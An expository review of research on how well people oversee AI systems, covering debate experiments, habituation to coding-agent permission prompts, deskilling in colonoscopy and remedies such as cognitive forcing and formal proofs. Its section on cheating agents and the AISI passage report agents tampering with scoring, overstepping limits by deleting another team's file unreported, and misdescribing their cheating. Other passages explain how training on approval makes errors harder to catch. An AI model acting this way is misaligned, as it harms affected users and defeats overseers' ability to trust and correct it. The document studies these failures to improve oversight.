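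*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which judges answered questions about stories that only their advisers could read. Judges were right 74% of the time with human advisers, many of them competitive debaters, and 80% of the time with GPT-4, a difference that could be chance. When arguing for the wrong answer, human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time and GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. GPT-4's developers had trained it to be honest and helpful, which may explain its lower rate.

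*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) varied the adviser's skill more systematically. One model wrote several versions of each argument and another picked the most persuasive, which is selection for approval on a small scale. As advisers became more persuasive, judges became less accurate, because the selection helped wrong answers more than right ones. The judges in this part of the study were language models, so the result is only indirect evidence about people.

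### Why half the answers being wrong matters

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people whether claims about COVID-19 were true, before and after a discussion with GPT-4o. With a single adviser, people ended up right in about 84% of the sessions where it argued for the truth and 37% of those where it didn't, according to the published counts. Overall, the advice seems not to have helped, since accuracy went from 61.4% before the discussion to 60.0% after it.

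If those two rates had stayed the same, an adviser that was right more than about 52% of the time would have made people more accurate. With an adviser that was right 95% of the time, people would have been right about 82% of the time. They would have done worse than the adviser because they rejected about 16% of its correct answers.

Consultancy is therefore a poor model of an honest and capable AI. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case and note that a model trained with human feedback may be right more than half the time. The low overall scores mostly reflect how often the adviser was wrong. An honest model also makes different errors. It fails on questions it finds hard, whereas an adviser assigned to defend a wrong answer may know the right one.

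The more useful figure is how often people reject the wrong answers, which was 37% in this case. That rate may be lower for a system with a good record, because judges who know that their adviser is wrong half the time have good reason to be suspicious. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, such judges were less accurate when GPT-4 argued for the right answer (74%) than when it argued for the wrong one (87%).

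### A good record makes the next error more persuasive

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, directly varied the AI adviser's track record. In one experiment, students answered a set of reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. With some students, GPT-4.5 argued for the right answer to all of the first four questions, and with others it argued for the wrong answer to all four. On the fifth question, it always argued against the student's answer, which was correct and which students were, on average, 95% sure of.

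| | Gave up the right answer after four correct pieces of advice | Gave up the right answer after four wrong pieces of advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Students learned the correct answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference between the two groups without feedback could be due to chance, so those students may have learned nothing about the adviser's quality. Feedback helped students resist the bad adviser, but it also made the good adviser's one error much more persuasive. This is some of the most direct evidence that people get worse at catching a system's errors after watching it succeed.

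The students may have been reasonable to give in. They had just seen the adviser correct them twice on questions where they were confidently wrong, so they had reason to take a third correction seriously. The adviser's argument also mattered a great deal. When the adviser stated an answer without discussing it, 25% of students with feedback gave up their own answer after four correct hints.

People could sometimes tell good arguments from bad ones. In the first conversations of two earlier experiments, before the adviser had a track record, students discussed questions they felt sure about. They switched to the adviser's answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. On the questions they were least sure about, the adviser was just as persuasive when it was wrong as when it was right. That is a bad sign for overseeing an AI that knows far more than its overseer,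 because the overseer would be unsure about most questions.

Students who received feedback noticed when an adviser was often wrong, but they couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them. An overseer would need to respond differently in those two cases.

### Adding a second adviser

In a *debate*, two advisers argue for opposite answers, and each can point out flaws in the other's case. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and also tested a single adviser. The table gives human judges' accuracy in this and the earlier studies.

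| Study | Advisers | One adviser | Two opposing advisers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments* | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Debate did better in four of the five comparisons. Stronger advisers also seem to make debate work better, at least with model judges, since Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. A second adviser is particularly useful for helping people keep correct beliefs. In the COVID-19 study, people with mainstream views gave up a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies.

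The newest result is weaker than it looks. Judges in the debate group started at 41.3% accuracy, below what guessing would give, so they would have improved by about nine points if they had dropped their first opinions and guessed. The percentages imply groups of about 90 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the reason their final scores differed. Judges did better when the researchers combined several people's answers after the debate. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

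Debate may also depend on conditions that an overseer can't always arrange. In the story experiments, the software marked genuine quotations, so judges could tell them from invented ones. Khan and colleagues warn that without this marking, a debater could make up an alternative story and the judge would have no way to find out. Every judge also chose between two answers, one of which was right. Someone reviewing an AI's plan for a power grid has no guarantee that either option is right, and both debaters might share the same mistake.

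*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gave people points for and against an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. This worked better than the other kinds of explanation tested, but 40.9% of the answers people accepted were still wrong.

### Current agents that cheat

Most of the researchers in these experiments told a model to argue for a wrong answer or trained a small one on a flawed reward. Current AI agents sometimes produce misleading results without any such instruction. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including how often agents cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini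 3.8 Flash.

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In Faisal's example, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. Someone who checked only whether there was more free space would have approved the work.

Capability alone doesn't seem to determine how often a model cheats. Two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. Both cheated much less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but 10 and 23 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. How a developer trains its models probably matters a lot.

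Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat, not how often people miss the cheating, some of which may be easy to spot. The rates also come from chosen scenarios, so an agent that cheats in 0.8% of them may cheat at a different rate on real tasks.

### Might more capable models be more honest?

Convincing errors could plausibly become less of a problem. The seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for correct answers, the models became more accurate and less misleading, and a more capable model can earn such rewards honestly more often. It may also be better at recognising when it is likely to be wrong.

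Even a weak overseer would be helped by a model that honestly marked the answers it was unsure of. Suppose a model gets 990 of 1,000 answers right and marks 50 as doubtful, including eight of its ten errors. By the break-even rule, an overseer who rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones would make the results worse by reviewing all 1,000. If the same overseer reviewed only the 50 doubtful answers, they would correct about five errors and spoil about four right answers. If those 50 included only four of the errors, the overseer would again do more harm than good, though only slightly.

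The evidence on whether models are candid in this way is mixed. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that small models' tendency to admit failure was unstable under reinforcement learning. Changing how the larger model was trained reduced its silence about failures and, to a lesser extent, its false claims of success.

Questioning a model afterwards isn't a dependable substitute. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on computer security tasks and counted it as cheating when they went beyond the task's limits or broke an explicit rule. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five did so and, when asked about it later, described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that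 more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect, even if they don't cheat more often.

Longer explanations may not help either if people don't examine them. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in a model's reasoning depended mainly on whether they agreed with its conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed.

The optimistic view is plausible in fields where developers can reward correctness itself because a computer can check a proof or run a program against thorough tests. It is less plausible for advice on a company merger or a patient's long-term care, where the outcome takes years to appear and has many causes. Developers may then have little to train on except what people thought of the advice. Overseers in those fields also have the least to check the advice against, so they are the most likely to face errors that training has made convincing.

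## Studies that follow overseers over time

Most participants in experiments so far worked with a system for an hour or two. Someone who oversees AI for a living may approve its work thousands of times a year, and that can change them in ways a single session can't reveal. They may get so used to approving that they stop reading, which psychologists call *habituation*. They may also lose skill from lack of practice.

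In the flight simulators, people missed a failure more often when it came late in a half-hour session, but that effect might have disappeared after a night's sleep. To study slower changes, researchers use logs, interviews and before-and-after comparisons. Logs record what thousands of people did, but usually not whether the outputs they approved were right, so researchers can't calculate a detection rate from them. In interviews, people can explain why they stopped checking, but only for the occasions they remember. A before-and-after comparison measures performance directly, though anything else that changed in the meantime could explain the result.

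Few studies still follow the same overseers over time. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers for six months. It cites a review suggesting that most research on these assistants does not track people over time. A large annual survey of programmers samples different people each year, so it can't show how any one person's views change.

### Checking that relaxes after success

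Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it. One checked the system's work at first but stopped after deciding it was doing a good job. Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Interviewees said they checked more when the stakes were high. Some knew at the time that they were skipping checks they should have made, while others realised it only afterwards.

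Twelve people's memories can't show how common this is, so the researchers also ran an experiment with 36 programmers. Each used a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that the automatic checks caught in two, and had an error that the checks missed in the other two. The instructions warned the programmers that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

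The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%. They fixed 12 of 24 when the error came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had done one correct task in between. This fits the interviewees' account, but the 1 of 11 comes from only six people. Some of the drop is probably chance, because the programmers had also caught 39% of silent errors before any visible failure. If their extra alertness had simply worn off, detection should have returned to about that level rather than dropping to 9%.

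In 65 of the 71 cases where people missed an error, they had done more than run the compulsory checks, but often they had only rerun an example or asked the agent to look over its own code. One billing program, for instance, ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the error, but rerunning the supplied example might not have. In five cases, people produced evidence of the error but didn't recognise it. When people left an error in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. An employer would learn little about reviewers' detection rate by counting the tests they ran or asking how sure they were.

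### What usage logs record

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses logs from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asked for permission before each action, but users could choose to approve all actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so about 20% of the time, and those with around 750 did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

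Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for when they are needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The two interruption rates are also hard to compare. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, which doesn't count as an interruption, while someone who has switched on automatic approval can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people paid no more attention than before. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in the few months covered was also an unusually heavy user, and may have been keener on automation from the start.

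By a Claude model's classification, users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without examining its work. The logs don't show how many errors passed without an interruption.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to software projects. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The reviewers may have become habituated, the agents may have improved, or both. The reviewers' median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, possibly only because they had more submissions waiting.

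Planted errors can help researchers tell whether overseers have become habituated or the code has improved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. At some point, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one in a permission request, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Gomes and McPeak, writing for Cursor, another maker of coding agents, also report that people stop reading carefully after enough requests.

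Both companies were promoting automated review to replace these requests. Anthropic's version, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, but the comparison doesn't include how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode blocked. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, and people protecting their own company's servers would probably be more careful. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, although testers who saw 50 requests may have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster.

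The testers would also have added very little to auto mode. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused six of those, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### Neglect or sensible allocation?

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most commands are probably harmless, so the 97% approval rate alone is little evidence of how carefully people review them. But the higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people save their effort for decisions where their opinion matters more.

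Developers also say they would prefer to work this way. In the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. In a smaller survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones.

People might catch more errors if they were asked less often. Suppose they refuse 17% of dangerous commands when they see few requests and 5% when they see many, as the testers did. Asking them about only some commands would then lead them to refuse more dangerous ones overall, as long as they were asked about at least 30% of the dangerous commands. That should be achievable when the type of command reveals the danger, as with deleting a database. It is much harder when the danger is a subtle mistake in a routine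 edit. Thirteen of the 21 users surveyed for *Hedwig* were worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

Giving fewer approvals can therefore be a sensible use of attention, at least for dangers that people or software can recognise in advance. The usage logs contain no evidence that better-timed interruptions also catch errors that look like ordinary work. The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most such errors, even though they reviewed one short program at a time.

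### Unaided detection in colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied 19 doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres that introduced an AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The AI was then on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after.

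Before doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without the AI. Differences in patients' age and sex did not explain this fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

But the centres' total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended a screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. In comments in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani raises the workload problem and asks whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead.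 The fall was also larger at the centres that started with the highest detection rates, and unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average anyway.

With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the AI was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant. Since AI usually raises detection, a change in patients or workload may have lowered detection both with and without the AI. Doctors becoming less careful in general would have the same effect. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

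van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a published letter with the same title, prefer to call the effect "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on an AI to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding what to do next. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues described their own work as hypothesis-generating. Sánchez also treats the result as no more than an early signal.

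### A trial that found no lasting loss

A Norwegian trial gives some evidence against a permanent loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used an AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or larger.

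| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first and last phases, but the trial was too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so it includes a fall almost as large as the one in the Polish study.

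The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary, which would fit a change of habit better than a lost skill. They also cite a three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though the doctors may have improved for other reasons.

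The Polish arrangement is closer to the position of most overseers, who will keep using AI. But neither team measured how many growths missed by the AI the doctors found. A doctor could become worse at finding growths without AI and still be just as good at finding the ones the AI misses, or the reverse.

### Bainbridge's irony

The worry about skill dates back at least to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work makes the remaining human job harder. The machine handles the ordinary cases, and the person must step in when something goes wrong. That takes skill and an up-to-date understanding of the situation, which people get largely by doing the ordinary work. Better automation can therefore leave them less prepared when they are most needed. For example, a driver whose car steers itself on clear roads all winter may be out of practice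 when it hands back control on black ice.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to people who supervise AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long-term use of AI weakens the attention, critical judgement and expertise that supervision requires. This is a position paper, and its evidence comes from other people's studies.

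Some of that evidence concerns agents directly. Mitchell and colleagues cite reports of people who stop paying attention to what they approve. They also cite interviews from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Those shortcuts are a weakness of reviewing plans instead of individual actions, since an agent may depart from even a carefully approved plan.

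The evidence of lasting harm is less direct, and includes studies of overreliance, critical thinking and brain activity in people who used AI for tasks such as writing essays. None of it establishes that supervising agents makes people worse at it over months or years. Using an AI to do a task is also different from checking its work. Someone who reviews code every day might get better at reviewing it while getting worse at writing it.

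Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. Tired overseers approve more bad work, developers train agents on those approvals, and the agents learn to produce work that is easier to approve without thinking. Wen and colleagues' experiments support the last step, since training on people's approval made a model's errors more convincing, but nobody has shown the whole loop in operation.

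They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise as it works, which is harder to keep up with. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues partly supports the objection. After programmers saw the results of their first three tasks, their detection of silent errors rose from 28% to 51%. They may simply have realised that the tasks contained traps, but their checking was at least able to improve. The study found no difference in fixing silent errors between programmers who often delegated work to agents and those who rarely did, although with 36 participants it could easily have missed one.

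### When lost skill matters

Bainbridge's argument depends on the person still being useful in hard cases. That may stop being true if an AI becomes better than its overseer at hard cases as well as easy ones. Losing skill makes oversight worse only if the skill would have helped the overseer catch an error, decide when to override the AI, or take over from it.

Suppose an AI finds 80 of every 100 growths, and a doctor working with it finds 40% of the ones it misses. Together they miss 12. If the doctor's ability to find those growths drops by a fifth, about as much as unaided detection fell in Poland, they miss 13.6. With an AI that finds 99 of every 100, the same drop raises the number missed from 0.6 to 0.68. The doctor would probably have found fewer than 40% of that AI's misses even before the drop, because they would be harder to see, so losing a fifth of that ability would add even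 fewer misses.

Skill loss may therefore harm routine oversight most while the competence gap is small or negative, because people still have corrections to make then. Practised fact-checkers, for example, outperformed the AI on sentences where its confidence was low. In the programming experiment, the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent errors and the six beginners fixed 17%. Groups that small give only rough estimates, but the difference suggests how much an employer could lose if today's beginners never become experts. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with AI may never build the skills to oversee it.

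Lost skill can still do harm when the competence gap is large. If a hospital's AI breaks down, doctors have to work alone, and the full loss in their unaided detection affects patients. A hospital could accept that risk if it can postpone colonoscopies until the AI is working again, but the operators of a power station or an aircraft usually can't wait.

An overseer can also know useful things without being better at the task. A programmer may be far worse than an agent at writing code but know that one customer still depends on an old file format. Users most often interrupted Claude Code to supply technical context or corrections, so this kind of knowledge could stay useful after the agent becomes the better programmer. But users may lose this knowledge too if they stop following the work. Twelve of the 21 experienced users surveyed for *Hedwig* worried about losing their understanding of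 the code.

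## Whether the known remedies and legal duties still work

Researchers have tested several ways to make people check automated advice more carefully, most of which encourage them to use an ability they already have. For example, a pilot who can read an engine gauge may only need a reason to look at it. These remedies may do little for an overseer who looks carefully at an AI's work and still can't tell whether it is wrong.

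### Accountability

People who must answer for their decisions have a reason to check them, but the evidence that this reduces errors is mixed. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. When Mosier and colleagues made some professional pilots accountable, however, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

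Accountability makes people try harder, so it helps only if trying harder reveals the error. In both experiments, people could find the error by reading an instrument. An engineer accountable for approving an AI's 400-page safety analysis could spend a week on it and still miss a flaw.

Rare errors also make it difficult to hold anyone accountable. Suppose two reviewers each handle 2,000 outputs a year from a system that is right 99.9% of the time, and every missed error is eventually discovered. One reviewer catches half of the errors and misses one a year on average, while the other approves everything unread and misses two. In about two years out of five, the careless reviewer's record would be at least as good as the careful one's.

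Accountability can even encourage deference, as it seems to have done for judges facing re-election. An AI's excellent record gives reviewers a defense if they wrongly accept its advice, but makes it harder for them to justify wrongly overruling it. Employers could weaken the incentive to defer by asking reviewers to show what they checked, whichever way they decided.

### When correcting the AI takes extra work

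The experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio and colleagues use as their main example of automation bias, also had less alarming results. In it, 2,784 online workers saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. Participants judged whether each figure was right, and half of them also had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's.

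The people with this extra work rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, so their accuracy did not fall. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject anything, without making them much worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. With a very reliable AI, that reluctance could raise average accuracy, although more errors would get through.

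The kind of error mattered much more than the extra work. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules about which emissions count. In one table, the AI's figure was right, but people needed to know about two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to see why, and only 21% judged it correctly. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the £0.75 bonus may have been too small.

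One recommended remedy is to split the work, so that one group judges the AI's figures and another supplies replacements. Reviewers would then have no reason to approve a figure just to save themselves work, and they wouldn't need to know the right answer. They would still have to recognise a wrong figure, which most study participants couldn't do when the error involved the rules.

Participants who were more sceptical of AI were also more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. But the AI was wrong four times in the seven tables that counted towards the results. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, which barely lowered their accuracy because there were only three to reject. With a system that is right 99% of the time, the same habit would probably lower their accuracy, so the result doesn't show that sceptics make the best overseers of highly capable AI.

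### Practice with failures

Trainers can also let people experience a system's failures before they rely on it. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 people who used an aid to diagnose faults in a simulated plant. Those who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

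Experiencing failures probably helps people only if they notice them. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, students became more resistant to a bad adviser when they learned the correct answers, but not when they got no feedback. Beck and colleagues first showed half of their participants three wrong figures and the other half three correct ones, which made no difference to how they judged the rest. Many in the first group may not have noticed the errors.

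Training overseers by showing them a system's failures could still help somewhat when the AI is better than they are, because people can learn where a system tends to fail without being able to do its job. For example, if they know that a coding agent sometimes deletes tests it can't pass, they can look for deleted tests even if they couldn't have written the program. But somebody has to discover the pattern first, and the next version of the agent may fail in other ways. Trainees who see failures far more often than they happen in practice may also become too suspicious.

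### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some remedies interrupt people at the moment of decision, a technique called *cognitive forcing*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite evidence that it improves clinicians' diagnoses more than teaching them about bias does. They tested it on 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right three-quarters of the time and otherwise failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

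Some people saw the AI's advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove. The researchers reported the last two columns, and the first is estimated from those two.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
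| Advice and explanation shown immediately | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 67% | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people under cognitive forcing were right more than three times as often as people shown the advice immediately, but they still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, apparently because people under cognitive forcing also benefited less from good advice. If these rates held as the AI improved, showing the advice immediately would give more right answers once the AI was right more than about 80% of the time, though small errors in the estimates could change that figure a lot. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer before they see the advice over having them wait briefly for it.

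In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) varied only the order of the steps. They modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a tool that officials in Catalonia use to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. The officials reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. In the first experiment, 150 people read witness statements and rated the probability that a defendant was guilty as low, medium or high. In the last of three cases, a supposed AI contradicted the statements.

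Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards. But when the people who had judged first then saw the assessment and had to confirm or change it, only 43.2% were right. In the other group, 34.2% were right at this step, and the difference between the groups could be due to chance. In a second experiment, the AI was wrong in three of nine cases. About 31% of those who judged first, and 30% of the others, were right in all three when they confirmed or changed the AI's assessment.

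Of the 74 people who had judged first in the first experiment, only 10 accepted the AI's wrong answer, while 32 gave the right one and 32 compromised on "medium". These compromises lost much of the benefit of judging independently, although compromising with an adviser who disagrees is often sensible. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the AI should give a second opinion after the person has decided, and that a third party should settle any disagreement.

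### When the first judgement is close to a guess

An independent first judgement is useful because disagreements show where to look for errors, but how useful it is depends on the overseer's skill. Suppose a question has two possible answers, an overseer working alone is right with probability h, and the overseer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When the AI is wrong, the two disagree if the overseer is right, which has probability h. When the AI is right, they disagree with probability 1 − h. A disagreement is therefore h/(1 − h) times as likely when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

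With an AI that is right 95% of the time, 1,000 cases would look like this:

| Overseer's accuracy alone | Disagreements | AI errors among them | Share of disagreements in which the AI is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 140 | 45 | 32% |
| 70% | 320 | 35 | 11% |
| 50% | 500 | 25 | 5% |

When the overseer is guessing, the AI is wrong in 5% of disagreements, the same rate as in all cases, so a manager who checked 500 random cases would find just as many errors as one who checked 500 disagreements. If people tend to fail on the same questions as the AI, disagreement is even less informative when the overseer is weaker than the AI.

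The non-experts who questioned GPT-3.5 in Recchia and colleagues' experiment committed to an answer first, but only 55% of those answers were right, so they had little independent judgement to protect from the AI's influence.

### Explanations

Many developers hoped that explanations would help people notice when an AI was wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this by having people judge whether product reviews were positive and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. Instead, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without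 examining its content.

An explanation can also mislead people when the AI's answer is right. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) had people inspect images of chocolate moulds for faulty bars. A simulated AI reported whether it had found a fault, and in half of the experiment a box also marked the area its answer was based on. The boxes made people faster. But when the AI correctly reported a fault and the box marked an intact area, people made more mistakes, presumably because they concluded that the AI had raised a false alarm. Eye-tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often.

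The highlighted routes in the maze experiments worked because they turned a hard problem into an easy check. Showing fact-checkers quoted evidence without a verdict helped some of them for a similar reason. A more capable AI might be better at producing explanations that people can check. But the benefit depends on wrong explanations containing signs of error that the overseer can recognise, and developers who train a model on people's approval may remove those signs.

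### Checks that are easier than the task

In some fields, people can verify an answer they could never have found. One example comes from the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had tried to settle since 1939. It concerns functions that take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a function measures how much the function stretches or shrinks space around each point. According to the conjecture, if that determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another function of the same kind can reverse the first.

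In 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), noted that it is extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. To verify such a counterexample, a reader can have a computer calculate the Jacobian determinant and then show that two different inputs give the same output, which means the function has no inverse. This check works even if the reader could not have found the counterexample, and it doesn't depend on the AI's reputation.

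Long proofs are hard to check by reading. But if the AI writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check whether each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The reader then doesn't have to judge the argument, so the check works equally well however much more competent the AI is than the reader, and it rejects invalid steps even when they are persuasive.

Someone must still judge whether the AI proved the right thing. Suppose an AI proves that a program always returns a list of names in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list also fits that description, because the description doesn't require the output to contain the same names as the input. The proof checker can't detect this omission. Reading the description is usually far easier than reading the proof, so the overseer's job becomes easier. For many decisions, though, nobody can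 write an adequate description. A computer can check that a program calculates drug doses according to a formula, but showing that the formula is safe takes medical evidence.

Overseers can also check results in bulk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes real-time oversight, in which people correct individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which they monitor a system's performance over many tasks and retrain or redesign it if necessary. A hospital manager who couldn't judge individual diagnoses could still notice that more patients were returning within a month. Systemic oversight requires observable outcomes, and it comes too late for the first patients or for an error that does irreversible damage.

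### AI reviewers

Developers can also have one AI review another's work, which may narrow the competence gap between the reviewer and the system under review. But AI reviewers can defer too. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao asked eleven configurations of language models whether each function in a set of C and C++ code contained a security flaw. They also gave the models notes from a tool that analyses code without running it. They falsified some of these notes, either by reporting a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or by reporting an existing check as missing (a false alarm).

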